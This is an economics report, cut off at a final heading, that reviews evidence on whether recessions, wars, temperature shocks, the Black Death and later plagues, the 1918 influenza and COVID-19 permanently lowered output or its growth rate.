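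Cerra and Saxena tested whether economies catch up after recessions, using data on 160 countries and 584 recessions. If economies catch up, growth should be unusually high just after a recession. Instead, growth in the first year of recovery was about 0.8 percentage points lower than in other years of expansion if the recession came with a banking crisis, and about 0.5 points lower if it did not. Africa and the poorest countries were exceptions in their earlier data.

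Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar (2019), in *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis*, found persistent output losses after 2008 both in countries that had a banking crisis at home and in those that did not, and traced much of the loss to weak investment.

There is also some evidence of growth effects. In their review, Cerra and colleagues describe a study by Olivier Blanchard, Eugenio Cerutti and Lawrence Summers of 122 recessions in 23 advanced economies. About two thirds left output below its earlier trend, and in about half of those cases growth was slower too. I would not put much weight on the slower growth, because productivity growth slowed across the rich world after the early 1970s. Growth would have been slower after almost any recession since then than before it, whether or not the recession caused the slowdown.

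### How deep does a contraction have to be?

These studies mostly compare crises with ordinary times. *The scarring effects of deep contractions* (Aikman, Drehmann and colleagues, 2023) instead tests whether lasting damage depends on the size of the fall. The researchers adjusted growth in 24 advanced and emerging economies from 1970 to 2019 for each country's trend and usual variability, then ranked year-long spells from worst to best. They measured growth over the ten years from the start of each contraction and compared it with ten-year growth from every other starting point. If a contraction has only a temporary effect, ten years should be enough to catch up, and the two averages will match.

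Output did not fully return to its old path after the worst fifth of contractions. Ten years after the worst 5 percent, it was about 4.75 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. For contractions between the 15th and 20th percentiles, the loss was about 1 percent, and milder ones had no measurable lasting effect. The largest losses remained after 15 years. The immediate cause mattered surprisingly little, as deep contractions that followed oil shocks or high interest rates did at least as much lasting damage as those in financial crises.

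This finding helps explain why the older debate was never settled. Most US recessions between the Great Depression and 2008 were shallow, so economists were looking for permanent damage mainly in the kind of recession that leaves none. The finding also conflicts less than it seems to with Cerra and Saxena's conclusion that all types of recession leave lasting losses. They define a recession by a year of negative growth, which occurred in only 16 percent of the years in their data, so most of their recessions would fall in or near the bottom fifth of a ranking like the one Aikman and colleagues used.

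Large booms did not permanently raise or lower output, so they don't offset the lasting losses that slumps tend to cause, and those losses accumulate. An economy that suffers a permanent 5 percent loss every 25 years grows 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly, on average, than one that avoids such losses, although each event has only a level effect. Cerra and Saxena think this is a large part of why poor countries, which have deeper and more frequent recessions, have failed to catch up with rich ones.

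This evidence doesn't show that the depth of a recession itself causes the damage, since a recession may be deep because its cause is lasting. Oil stayed expensive for years after 1973, for example, and a country that had to pay more for its energy would have been poorer even if its recession had been mild.

### Is the old path too high?

The most common objection to these results is that economies overheat before a crisis. If output was unsustainably high in 2007, measuring the loss against a trend line through 2007 exaggerates it, and extending the boom's growth rate exaggerates it more.

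Cerra and Saxena tested whether growth is unusually fast before recessions and financial crises. In the three years before recessions and banking crises, growth was about 0.4 percentage points lower than in the same country's other expansions, and before currency crises there was no clear difference. Aikman and colleagues moved their starting point back two or three years, to before any likely boom, and still found lasting losses. A housing or credit boom can last longer than three years, but Cerra and Saxena's test would miss it only if it had no effect on total growth.

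However, slow growth before a crisis strengthens another objection, that slowdowns cause crises. When growth falls short of what borrowers and lenders expected, debts go bad. On this view, the slowdown would have happened even without the crisis. John Fernald and co-authors argue that US productivity growth had already slowed before the financial crisis, which leaves less of the slowdown to attribute to the crisis. Cerra and Saxena reply that forecasters were too optimistic before crises, so the slowdown was not expected. But forecasters would also have been too optimistic if growth had already begun to slow and they had missed it.

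A better reply uses shocks that a country's own economy did not cause. When a country fixes its exchange rate to another currency and lets money move freely, its central bank has to follow foreign interest rates whatever is happening at home. Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor used this to study 17 countries over 125 years. They found, according to Cerra and colleagues, that a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates lowered output by about 6 percent over the next 12 years, or about 2.5 percent in the period since the Second World War. In standard theory, such a rise has only a temporary effect. The gap between the two estimates is a reason for some caution about the size of the effect, but a coming slowdown at home cannot easily explain the result.

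The choice of trend still affects how severe a contraction must be to leave lasting losses. When Aikman and colleagues tried other ways of removing the trend, including not removing it at all, the worst contractions always left lasting losses, but the severity cutoff moved between about the 10th and the 25th percentile. In data since 2000, only the very worst contractions had lasting effects. It is therefore fairly well established that deep contractions have level effects, but uncertain how deep they must be.

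It is also unclear how permanent these losses are. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) found that lasting damage from falls in demand came through fewer jobs and less investment, while output per worker hardly changed. More people were unemployed for long periods or stopped looking for work. If so, the loss should eventually fade as these people retire and younger workers replace them. Western Europe's unemployment, which prompted economists to start writing about hysteresis in the 1980s, did eventually fall. Firms also cut back research in slumps, and growth theory suggests that the resulting loss could last longer.

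### After disasters, half a century

Most of these studies stop after ten or fifteen years. *Recovery from economic disasters* (Ćorić and Škrabić Perić, 2024) follows output for up to sixty. It defines a disaster as a fall of at least 10 percent in output or consumption over one or more years, which includes the world wars, the Great Depression and many national collapses. Its historical data cover 180 disasters in 38 countries over two centuries. The paper estimates how far output is from where it would have been without the disaster, using local projections, which run a separate regression for each number of years after the event. It also controls for later disasters, so that if a country was struck in 1914 and again in 1940, the second loss is not counted as part of the first.

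On average, output was 26 percent below its old path after four years, 20 percent below after twenty, and about 8 percent below after 53. The gap closed at around sixty years. Countries differed widely.

| Percent below the old path | 4 years after the start | 10 years | 20 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 countries, 1800s to 2009 | 26 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| 20 OECD (mostly rich) countries | 27 | 17 | 13 | 11 |
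| 18 other countries | 26 | 27 | 28 | 27 |
| 182 countries, disasters since the Second World War | 34 | 34 | 27 | 25 |

The rich countries had recovered half of their loss after 20 years, while the others had recovered none of theirs after 25. Recovery from disasters since 1945, which struck mainly outside the rich world, had barely begun after a decade.

The evidence for full recovery after sixty years is thinner. The historical data end in 2009, so only disasters that began before 1950 can be followed to the sixtieth year, and for rich countries the decades that followed included the fastest growth in their history. The estimated recovery is much slower than in Solow's model, where an economy rebuilds half of its lost machines in 13 years. It is closer to the equivalent figure of 35 years that Mankiw, Romer and Weil got when they added skills to the model.

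### Wars

The recoveries after 1945 were unusually fast by comparison. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, German output per head in 1946 was little more than a third of what it would have been if growth had continued at its 1870–1913 rate. It was back on that path by 1960 and about a quarter above it by 1973. France and Japan also rose above their own 1870–1913 paths during the 1950s, and in 1973 Japan's output per head was more than three times what its path implied.

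That Japanese figure reflects Japan's growth path more than the effects of the war. In 1913 Japan was a poor country with a great deal of foreign technology still to adopt, and its growth in the 1950s and 1960s combined rebuilding with catching up. A country at the technological frontier cannot catch up in this way. Germany offers a cleaner comparison, and its recovery was still far quicker than rebuilding alone would allow. Much of the collapse of 1945 and 1946 came from a worthless currency, broken railways and the division of the country, all of which can be fixed faster than a factory can be replaced. Most engineers and skilled workers had survived, millions of refugees added to the workforce, and Germany could copy American methods.

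Bombed cities recovered too. Allied bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, but Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) that most cities regained their earlier rank by population within about 15 years. Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their earlier growth paths. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (2011), Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland compared heavily and lightly bombed districts and found no lasting difference in poverty, population density or literacy by around 2002.

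Both results concern places within one country. A ruined city can draw people and money from the rest of the nation, and it still has its harbour. If the bombing had made all of Japan or Vietnam poorer, comparisons between cities or districts would not reveal it. The results are therefore good evidence that destroying buildings does not permanently change a location, but weak evidence about whether the national economy returns to its old path.

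Other wars had much worse aftermaths. Iraq fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost the war that followed, spent more than a decade under sanctions and was invaded in 2003. By then its people were far poorer than they had been in 1979. Some of that gap exists because high oil prices inflated incomes in 1979, but most of it came from one shock following another before the economy could recover. The sanctions also cut Iraq off from the trade and foreign technology that West Germany and Japan had in abundance.

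Civil wars are the most common kind of war today. Cerra and Saxena (2008) found that output partially rebounded after them, which made them look less damaging than banking crises. Mueller (2012), in a comment on the paper, showed that this rebound came from how the wars had been coded. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduced output by 18 percent, more than any other crisis Cerra and Saxena had studied.

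The record after wars therefore fits the theory reasonably well. When a war destroyed mainly capital, and a country still had its people, skills and access to foreign technology afterwards, even enormous losses were temporary. Where fighting resumed or institutions collapsed, output stayed low for decades.

### Do hot years lower output or growth?

Climate economists have also debated whether weather shocks change the level of output or its growth rate. The effects of weather are easier to isolate than those of financial crises, because a country's economy does not cause its hot years.

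Suppose a temperature T affects output per head in two ways. It changes this year's output by β percent per degree, for example because crops fail and people work more slowly. It also changes the growth of productivity by γ points per degree, perhaps because firms invest less. Growth in year t is then

growth(t) = g + (β + γ)·T(t) − β·T(t−1)

The coefficient on last year's temperature has the opposite sign because output rebounds when the weather returns to normal. Adding the two coefficients cancels β and leaves γ. The test therefore regresses growth on this year's and earlier years' temperatures and checks whether the coefficients sum to zero.

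In this literature, "level effect" and "growth effect" describe the result of a permanently hotter climate. If γ is zero, permanent warming has a level effect, and a single hot year affects output only temporarily. If γ is negative, permanent warming has a growth effect, and a single hot year lowers output permanently, which is a level effect. People who quote these papers often mix the two up.

Projected climate damage depends heavily on whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth rate. Suppose the world warms steadily by three degrees over 80 years. If each degree lowers the level of output by 1 percent, the world ends up 3 percent poorer than it would have been without warming. If each degree instead lowers annual growth by 1 percentage point, the world ends up about 70 percent poorer.

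Using data on 125 countries from 1950 to 2003, Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2012) found in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* that a year one degree warmer reduced growth by 1.3 percentage points in poor countries but had no clear effect in rich ones. The loss in poor countries remained when they included up to ten years of past temperatures, which suggested a growth effect. In *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel (2015) fitted one curve for all countries and found that growth peaked at an average temperature of about 13°C. They projected that unchecked warming would lower average world income by about 23 percent by 2100. Their headline projection allowed temperature to affect growth, but when they added temperatures from earlier years, the estimates became too imprecise to tell a growth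 effect from a level effect.

Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature Relationship*, estimated 800 plausible versions of the model and tested how well each predicted data not used to estimate it. Many were statistically indistinguishable, including some with no temperature effect at all. Among the best performers, models with growth effects gave estimates for GDP in 2100 that ranged from an 84 percent loss to a 359 percent gain. Models with level effects clustered around losses of 1 to 3 percent, and the models with lags favoured level effects. As in Christiano and Eichenbaum's work, small changes in the specification reverse the long-run conclusion, and the data do not show which specification to choose.

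In *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (2024), Ishan Nath, Valerie Ramey and Peter Klenow take a position between pure level models and pure growth models. They point out that countries' growth rates do not drift apart forever, because technology flows between them, so a hot country is unlikely to fall behind at a constant rate for a century. They also found that the damage from a temperature shock lasts for years, partly because a hot year tends to be followed by more hot years. Their projected losses are several times larger than those of pure level models and much smaller than those of pure growth models. I find this the most convincing position in the dispute, mainly because it does not rest on the lag coefficients alone.

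The estimates remain fragile. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published much larger losses in *Nature* in 2024, but the journal retracted the paper in December 2025. Critics had shown that removing just one country, Uzbekistan, whose data were faulty, cut the projected loss in 2100 from 62 to 23 percent.

Most comparisons between countries also cannot measure a shock that slows the technological frontier for everyone, because they remove whatever happens to the whole world in a given year. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, instead used changes in global temperature and estimated that one degree of warming lowers world output by 12 percent, several times the usual figure. But they had only one series for world output, with about sixty years of good data, so their estimate has the same shortage of observations as a study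 of a single country's growth.

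## What did the Black Death, later plagues and the 1918 influenza do to incomes?

The Black Death killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352, and for generations afterwards workers in England and northern Italy earned more than their ancestors had. Plagues almost as deadly struck Italy in the 1600s, and its northern cities still had not recovered by 1800. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed about 40 million people, but economists still disagree about whether it affected later incomes.

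### Why deaths could make survivors richer

Before industrialization most people lived off the land, and the amount of land was fixed. Economists call such economies Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who argued in 1798 that population grows until it has used up any improvement in living standards. The simplest version of the model puts land, Z, where Solow's model has capital:

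Y = A·Z^α·L^(1−α)

Output per head is then

Y/L = A·(Z/L)^α

which rises whenever there is more land for each person. Suppose α is one half and a plague kills 40 percent of the people. Total output falls 23 percent, but output per head rises 29 percent, because each survivor has two thirds more land. In Solow's model a similar gain fades within decades, as surplus machines wear out. Land doesn't wear out, so the gain lasts until the population grows back.

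The population grows back because people with more to eat marry earlier and fewer of their children die. Population growth stops when output per head has fallen to the level at which births equal deaths. In this model, a plague therefore affects total output and output per head only temporarily.

Population can take centuries to recover, though. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson 2021) estimates that in England before industrialization, a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. If the population is x percent too small, wages are about α·x percent too high, so the population gap closes at a rate of α·b/ln 2 per decade, where b is the increase in population growth from a doubling of income. With α at one half, 2 to 4 percent of the gap closes each decade, and half of the lost population is still missing after 160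 to 320 years. The paper's own estimate of the half-life is more than a century, and two earlier studies estimated 107 and 431 years. A hundred years after the plague, people could not have distinguished this temporary effect from a level effect.

### England after the Black Death

England is the best-documented case. *Longer-run economic consequences of pandemics* (Jordà, Singh and Taylor, 2021) cites estimates by the economic historian Gregory Clark that the Black Death cost England 25 to 40 percent of its labour supply, roughly doubled real wages and cut the return on land from about 8 percent to 5 percent. The death toll is uncertain. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), a survey of the research, puts English mortality at around 55 percent.

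Incomes in England fell before they rose. Crops went unharvested, building projects stopped and prices rose 27 percent between 1348 and 1350. Parliament and the king capped wages, and real wages fell by about 20 percent in two years. Output per head fell 6 percent in the first year. Wages then rose until the middle of the fifteenth century, because plague kept coming back and the population kept shrinking. By 1450 England had about half as many people as in 1300.

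The simple model cannot explain a doubling of wages. With α at one half, halving the population raises wages and output per head by 41 percent each. In the English data, wages rose far more than output per head, which rose by only about a third. This may be partly because land is a poor substitute for labour. Jedwab and colleagues cite an estimate by Joshua Wilde that the elasticity of substitution between the two in England was 0.6, where the simple model assumes 1. Using 0.6 in the model, I calculate that halving the population raises output per head by 36 percent and wages by 67 percent, at the expense of landlords.

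People may also have worked less. By one estimate, English peasants worked about 264 days a year before the plague and 200 to 210 days after it. A labourer whose daily wage doubled but who worked 205 days instead of 264 would have earned only 55 percent more a year. The historian John Hatcher doubts that labourers chose all of this extra leisure, because they could not count on finding farm work at the recorded wages for 250 days a year.

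Whether England's gain was permanent depends on the measure. Bouscasse and colleagues find that wages and population moved along a single curve for three centuries, with wages rising as the population fell and dropping again as it recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests a transitory effect. But Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *The Three Horsemen of Riches*, cite estimates by Stephen Broadberry and co-authors that British output per head rose by about a third after the plague and remained that high until the Industrial Revolution, which would be a level effect. Both findings could be right if people made up for falling daily wages after 1450 by working more days, but there is little evidence on days worked.

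### Where survivors did not gain

Spain and Egypt did worse. In Spain, both real wages and output per head fell until the end of the fourteenth century, although fewer people died there than in England or Italy. Jedwab and colleagues attribute this to Spain already having plenty of land and too few people before the plague, so survivors gained little from extra land and were hurt by the loss of customers and trading partners. Historians call the harm from lost trade a Smithian effect, after Adam Smith, who argued that a larger market allows people to specialize and so produce more.

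Egyptian farming depended on irrigation works that needed the same upkeep however many people there were. After the Black Death, too few workers were left to maintain them, so canals and dykes decayed, fields flooded and some farmers turned to banditry. Real wages in Cairo fell in the following century.

Northern Italy came closest to the Malthusian prediction. Unskilled wages in Florence rose 87 percent in the first two years after the Black Death, and over the next half century wages and output per head rose by similar amounts. When the population recovered in the sixteenth century, both began to fall, and they kept falling until the nineteenth.

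The plague could raise or lower incomes, depending on whether land or people had been scarce beforehand and on how much of the economy relied on things a smaller population could not maintain.

### Did the plague change Europe's path for good?

Some economists think the Black Death started western Europe's rise. Voigtländer and Voth explain how a single shock could raise incomes permanently even in a Malthusian economy. In the standard model, death rates fall as people get richer, so the population always grows back to the same size. In their version, death rates rise with income over some range. People with higher wages bought more manufactured goods, which came from towns, and European towns were so unhealthy that deaths there far exceeded births. Richer subjects also paid more tax, which princes spent on wars, and armies and merchants spread disease.

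This creates two stable levels of income, one poor and fairly healthy, the other richer and deadlier, with a threshold between them. After a small epidemic, wages rise for a while and then fall back. The Black Death was large enough to push wages over the threshold, and the economy settled at the higher income level. Voigtländer and Voth call this a ratchet effect, and in their calibration it accounts for the rise in European incomes and urbanization up to 1700 without any new technology. China had healthier cities and fewer wars, so the effect of the same shock would have worn off there.

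This is a level effect on income per head, although Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, in their work on cities, describe the permanent rise in incomes in parts of Europe as a possible growth effect.

Some evidence fits the theory. Across 15 European countries, Jedwab and colleagues found that those with higher mortality later urbanized more. A 40 percent death rate was associated with a rise of 6 to 10 percentage points in the urban share of the population by 1750. But 15 countries is a small sample, and Europe's urban share rose only about 5 points between 1300 and 1750. Northern Italy also fits the theory poorly, because it lost its gains despite having crowded cities and frequent wars.

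A second theory is that later marriage kept wages high by reducing births. Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *How the West “Invented” Fertility Restriction*, argue that after the plague landowners turned empty fields over to livestock, which gave women paid work and a reason to put off marriage. They estimate that late marriage cut births in Western Europe by about a third between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries.

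Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reject this theory in *Did the Black Death cause economic development by ‘inventing’ fertility restriction?* They argue that women in medieval England did not have to stay single to work with livestock, and that the link between livestock farming and the age of marriage does not hold up statistically. Voigtländer and Voth (2022), in *Reply to Edwards and Ogilvie*, accuse them of misunderstanding the argument and making basic econometric errors. Other evidence weakens the theory regardless of who is right about the statistics. Judith Bennett found signs of late marriage among poorer English people a century before the plague, and late marriage was just as common in parts of central Europe that stagnated.

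A third theory is that scarce workers could bargain their way out of serfdom. Serfdom declined sharply in western Europe between 1300 and 1500, but in eastern Europe lords introduced or tightened it after 1500. Scarce labour gives peasants more bargaining power, but it also gives lords more reason to bind them to the land, so the plague alone can't explain why the two regions diverged.

If the Black Death had a growth effect, it should show up in productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, then grew about 2 percent per decade until 1800 and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. *Microbes and Markets* (Clark 2001) likewise found no sign that the plague changed the efficiency of English farming. The plague could still have contributed to growth that began 250 years later, through towns or the end of serfdom. But so much else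 happened in between, including the printing press, the Reformation and the expansion of overseas trade, that I doubt anyone can isolate the plague's share.

### Italy's plagues of the seventeenth century

The plague of 1629 and 1630 killed an estimated 30 to 35 percent of northern Italians, about two million people. Another in 1656 and 1657 killed at least 30 percent of the population of the Kingdom of Naples. Alfani (2019), in *Plague and long-term development*, reports hardly any evidence that Italians benefited, although on the Malthusian view they should have gained as the English had after 1348.

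Guido Alfani and Marco Percoco use death rates from 56 Italian cities. The cities that the plague hit hardest grew more slowly, and the effect was still visible in 1800. In northern Italy, the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000 fell from about 20.4 percent in 1600 to 16.1 percent in 1700. They find that the plague lowered both the size of the urban population and its growth rate, so in this report's terms they claim a level effect and a growth effect.

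Plague repeatedly struck northern Europe in the same century, but its cities grew rapidly. London went from about 200,000 people to 575,000, and Amsterdam from 54,000 to about 200,000. Alfani (2011), in *Plague in Seventeenth Century Europe and the Decline of Italy*, attributes the difference to how widely plague spread through the countryside. Plague missed only five of 83 northern Italian communities with burial records during the century. In Devon, 43 percent of parishes had no epidemic between 1565 and 1666. English and Dutch villages therefore still had young people to send to the cities, while Italian villages had lost as large a share of their people as the towns. Venice, which lost about 46,500 of its 141,000 inhabitants, took 70 to 80 years to recover.

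The plague also came at a bad time for Italian manufacturers, who were already losing customers to Dutch and English competitors. It killed skilled workers and shrank the home market just as these rivals were expanding. By the time the population had recovered, around 1680 or 1690 in the north, the manufacturers had lost their markets. The Black Death had struck nearly all of Europe at once, so no region had to compete with rivals that had escaped it.

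These population estimates can show that Venice shrank but not that Venetians got poorer, and the Malthusian claim is about income per head. Other historians argue that survivors gained, and Alfani himself presented the damage to the economy as a hypothesis in 2011. The urban share of Spain's population also fell by about a fifth in the same century even though its total population grew, so something besides deaths was probably hurting the cities of southern Europe.

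### Nineteen pandemics and seven centuries of interest rates

Jordà and colleagues examined whether pandemics have lasting effects by studying 19 that each killed at least 100,000 people, from the Black Death to the 2009 swine flu. Few countries have output figures going back that far, but records of what lenders earned on long-term debt survive from the 1300s. The study combines these records for France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain.

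Interest rates reflect how scarce capital is. A pandemic leaves more capital per worker, so each extra unit of capital earns less and interest rates fall. Frightened survivors may also save more, which would lower rates further. A war destroys capital and makes governments borrow, so rates should rise.

Yearly rates jump about with harvests and wars, so the researchers first estimated the natural rate, meaning the inflation-adjusted rate at which saving matches investment with stable prices. They treated the observed rate as the natural rate plus noise, and assumed that the natural rate drifts a little each year. Then they ran local projections for each number of years h after a pandemic:

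r(t+h) − r(t−1) = a_h + b_h·P(t) + controls + error

r is the natural rate, and P(t) is 1 if a pandemic ended in year t and 0 otherwise. The controls are the previous ten years of interest rates and pandemics. The coefficient b_h is the average difference a pandemic makes after h years. The method assumes that epidemics arrive more or less at random, which is more reasonable for a plague than for a banking crisis.

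After 20 years the natural rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower than it would have been without the pandemic. After 40 years it was still about 1 point lower, though by then the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The often-repeated finding that rates return to normal after 40 years comes from an earlier version of the study, which covered 15 pandemics. Jordà, Singh and Taylor described that version for general readers in *History shows COVID-19’s economic fallout may be with us for decades*.

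The table compares pandemics with wars since 1495, when the records of war deaths begin, so it excludes the Black Death. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Years afterwards | Natural rate after pandemics (points) | Natural rate after wars (points) | English GDP per head after pandemics (%) | English GDP per head after wars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.03 (0.33) | +0.24 (0.22) | +1.6 (1.8) | −1.0 (1.2) |
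| 20 | −1.30 (0.44) | +0.60 (0.29) | +5.1 (2.5) | −0.9 (1.7) |
| 30 | −1.04 (0.53) | +0.58 (0.35) | +4.3 (3.0) | +0.5 (2.0) |
| 40 | −0.77 (0.60) | +0.19 (0.40) | +8.0 (3.5) | +1.4 (2.3) |

Interest rates fell after pandemics and rose after wars, as the theory predicts. British real wages were about 8 percent higher 40 years after a pandemic, and English GDP per head was also about 8 percent higher, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 15 percent.

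The pattern in interest rates is fairly robust. It remained when the researchers left out the six smallest pandemics, or the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. When they assigned 19 imaginary pandemics to random years and repeated this a thousand times, the average effect was close to zero.

The fall in interest rates after pandemics is more convincing than the explanation that deaths caused it. In Solow's model, if capital earns 10 percent a year before wear and tear, an epidemic has to kill about a fifth of all workers to lower that return by 1.5 percentage points. Most of the 19 pandemics killed well under 1 percent of Europeans. If deaths were the cause, leaving out the two deadliest pandemics should have shrunk the estimated effect a great deal, but it made no material difference. In the model, returns also fall at once and then recover, whereas the estimated effect is near zero after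 ten years and largest after twenty. Smoothing the interest rate accounts for some of that delay, but perhaps not all.

Estimates of the death toll for some plagues differ by a factor of five or ten, so the study records only whether each pandemic happened. It therefore cannot test whether deadlier pandemics had larger effects, which would be the most direct check on the theory.

The GDP result comes only from Britain, which is an unusual case. Its natural rate responded much less than those of France, Italy and Spain, and several of the pandemics since 1495, such as the plagues of Naples and Seville, killed few or no people in England. Also, 11 of the 19 pandemics came after 1815, when English incomes were growing much faster than in earlier centuries. Incomes would have risen more after those pandemics than after an average year since 1495 even if the pandemics had no effect, and controlling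 for the previous ten years may remove only part of this difference. I consider the 8 percent estimate weak evidence.

Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2022*, also doubt that population drives interest rates over the long run. They find that real rates have fallen along a steady trend since the Renaissance and tend to return to it after a shock. This conflicts with Jordà and colleagues' assumption that the natural rate drifts. But they also find that the Black Death was one of only two events that consistently mark a turning point.

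Forty years is also too short to distinguish a slow transition from a level effect. The fall in interest rates seems to fade, as it should in theory. The rise in GDP per head has not begun to fade after 40 years, but in a Malthusian economy it would hardly have had time to.

### The influenza of 1918

Marginal Revolution's *Longer-run economic consequences of pandemics* (2020), a blog post on the interest-rate study, noted that the 1918 influenza brought no comparable stagnation. The influenza killed about 2 percent of the world's people, many of them young adults. In Solow's model, losing 2 percent of workers lowers total output by 1.3 percent and raises output per worker by 0.7 percent, changes too small to detect in the statistics of the time. Any large effect must have come from illness, fear and closed businesses.

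Those effects are hard to separate from the First World War's, because the deadliest wave arrived in the autumn of 1918, as the war was ending. In *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng (2020) collected influenza deaths for 48 countries and related each country's growth separately to its influenza deaths and its war deaths. They estimated that the influenza lowered GDP by about 6 percent and consumption by about 8 percent in a typical country. For the United States, where the influenza killed about half a percent of the population, their estimate implies a GDP loss of roughly 1.5 percent. These figures measure the fall during the pandemic and don't show whether output later returned to its old path.

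Studies within the United States mostly suggest that the 1918 influenza hurt the economy. Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner at first reported, in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (2020), that it cut manufacturing output by 18 percent, with a persistent decline in the places it hit hardest. They also found that cities which closed schools and banned gatherings early grew faster afterwards. Andrew Lilley, Matthew Lilley and Gianluca Rinaldi replied that those cities, many of them in the West, had already been growing faster before 1918. Once they allowed for this, they could not tell whether closures had helped or harmed growth. The more cautious version that Correia and colleagues published in 2022 describes similar short-run disruption in strict and lenient cities, and no sign that closures did harm in the following years.

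François Velde's study of weekly and monthly US data also suggests that the 1918 influenza reduced output only briefly. Industrial output fell sharply in the autumn of 1918 but rebounded within months, shops were little affected, and business failures did not rise. Velde thinks the Armistice may have prolonged the recession slightly.

Elizabeth Brainerd and Mark Siegler (2003), in *The Economic Effects of the 1918 Influenza Epidemic*, found that the US states with the most deaths grew faster in the 1920s. Each additional death per thousand people was associated with at least 0.2 percentage points more annual growth in income per head over a decade. Scarce labour, which raised survivors' incomes after the Black Death, can explain little of this. Five extra deaths per thousand would mean 10 percent more income after ten years, but the extra capital per worker would raise income by less than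 0.2 percent. A rebound from a low starting point is a more likely explanation, because Brainerd and Siegler measured growth from 1919–21, right after the epidemic.

Sweden stayed out of the war and kept good regional records, which makes it a cleaner test. Martin Karlsson, Therese Nilsson and Stefan Pichler (2014) compared Swedish regions with more and fewer influenza deaths and found no noticeable change in earnings. Income from capital fell in the worst-hit regions, and more people ended up in poorhouses, probably because many families had lost the person who supported them. The fall in capital income fits the theory of scarce labour, but the lack of a rise in earnings does not.

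The 1918 influenza may have done its most lasting damage to people exposed to it before birth. Douglas Almond's *Is the 1918 Influenza Pandemic Over?* (2006) found that Americans whose mothers were pregnant during the epidemic had less schooling and lower incomes as adults than those born just before or after. Critics pointed out that the war had taken many healthier and better-off men away from home, so the fathers of those children were poorer than usual. Later estimates differ on how much of the effect remains after accounting for the fathers' backgrounds. Even if the whole effect was real, it was limited to people born within about a year of one another and ended when they retired.

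The main evidence on invention comes from *Lockdowns and Innovation* (Enrico Berkes, Olivier Deschênes, Ruben Gaetani and colleagues, 2020), which compares patents from 50 large US cities according to how long each kept its restrictions in place. Cities with longer closures did not patent less during the 1918 pandemic than cities with shorter ones, and they patented more afterwards, even though inventors learn from meeting one another. The researchers suggest that closures may have protected other things that invention depends on.

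That comparison can't detect a fall in invention that affected every city equally, so it measures the effect of closures, not of the influenza as a whole. But the total loss could hardly have been large. If a full year without research leaves knowledge 2 percent below its old path, a complete halt of two months would have left it a third of a percent below.

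## What did COVID-19 do to output and productivity?

World output fell 2.7 percent in 2020 and recovered quickly in 2021. Since then it has stayed about 3 percent below the path that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected just before the pandemic. That looks like a level effect, but outcomes differ widely between countries. The United States is well above its pre-pandemic path, rich countries as a group are back on theirs, and most poorer countries are still far below. Some of the largest gaps opened after 2021, for reasons that had little to do with the virus.

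### What forecasters expected

*After-Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Barrett, Das and colleagues, 2021) presents the IMF's main forecast of lasting damage. It compares the IMF's January 2020 and April 2021 projections of output in 2024. The later projection for world output was about 3 percent lower. Barrett, Das and colleagues expected larger losses in poorer countries than in rich ones, and in countries where tourism or services made up more of the economy. The forecast assumed that banks would stay sound and that the world would control the virus by the end of 2022.

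To see whether such a loss was plausible, they also used local projections to study 586 recessions in 115 countries between 1957 and 2019. Seven years after an ordinary recession began, output per head was about 3 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The loss was about 10 percent after recessions that came with a financial crisis and about 7 percent after those that came with an epidemic. In rich countries, deep recessions that lasted only one year left no clear loss after seven years, but similar recessions in emerging and developing economies left a loss of nearly 6 percent.

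In VoxEU's *The scarring effects of COVID-19 on the global economy*, European Central Bank staff found milder damage from epidemics. The effect of SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika on potential output faded within about two years, while financial crises still lowered it by about 5 percent after eight. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The bank's staff counted a country as affected if it had at least ten cases, so their average includes many countries that the disease hardly touched. Barrett and colleagues looked only at epidemics that coincided with a recession, including the 2009 swine flu, which arrived during the worst global recession in decades. Although they controlled for financial crises and for the year, their estimate for epidemics may still include some of that recession's damage. Neither set of epidemics closed much of the world economy, so both were weak guides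 to 2020.

In *The Impact of COVID on Potential Output*, Fernald and Li (2021) expected a modest level effect in the United States, with less capital and fewer people in work than earlier estimates had assumed, but little change in the slow growth rate from before the recession. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility also predicted a level effect. It first assumed that the pandemic would permanently lower British output by 3 percent, then cut the figure to 2 percent in October 2021 as the recovery beat its expectations. The World Bank was more pessimistic, warning in January 2021 that the world was heading for a decade of disappointing growth unless governments made substantial reforms.

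According to CFI.co's *Permanent Output Losses from the Pandemic* (2021), by the autumn of 2021 the IMF was forecasting that 2024 output in the United States and the emerging economies of Eastern Europe would be higher than it had projected before the pandemic. It expected output in most other countries to be lower than projected.

### Output against the old path

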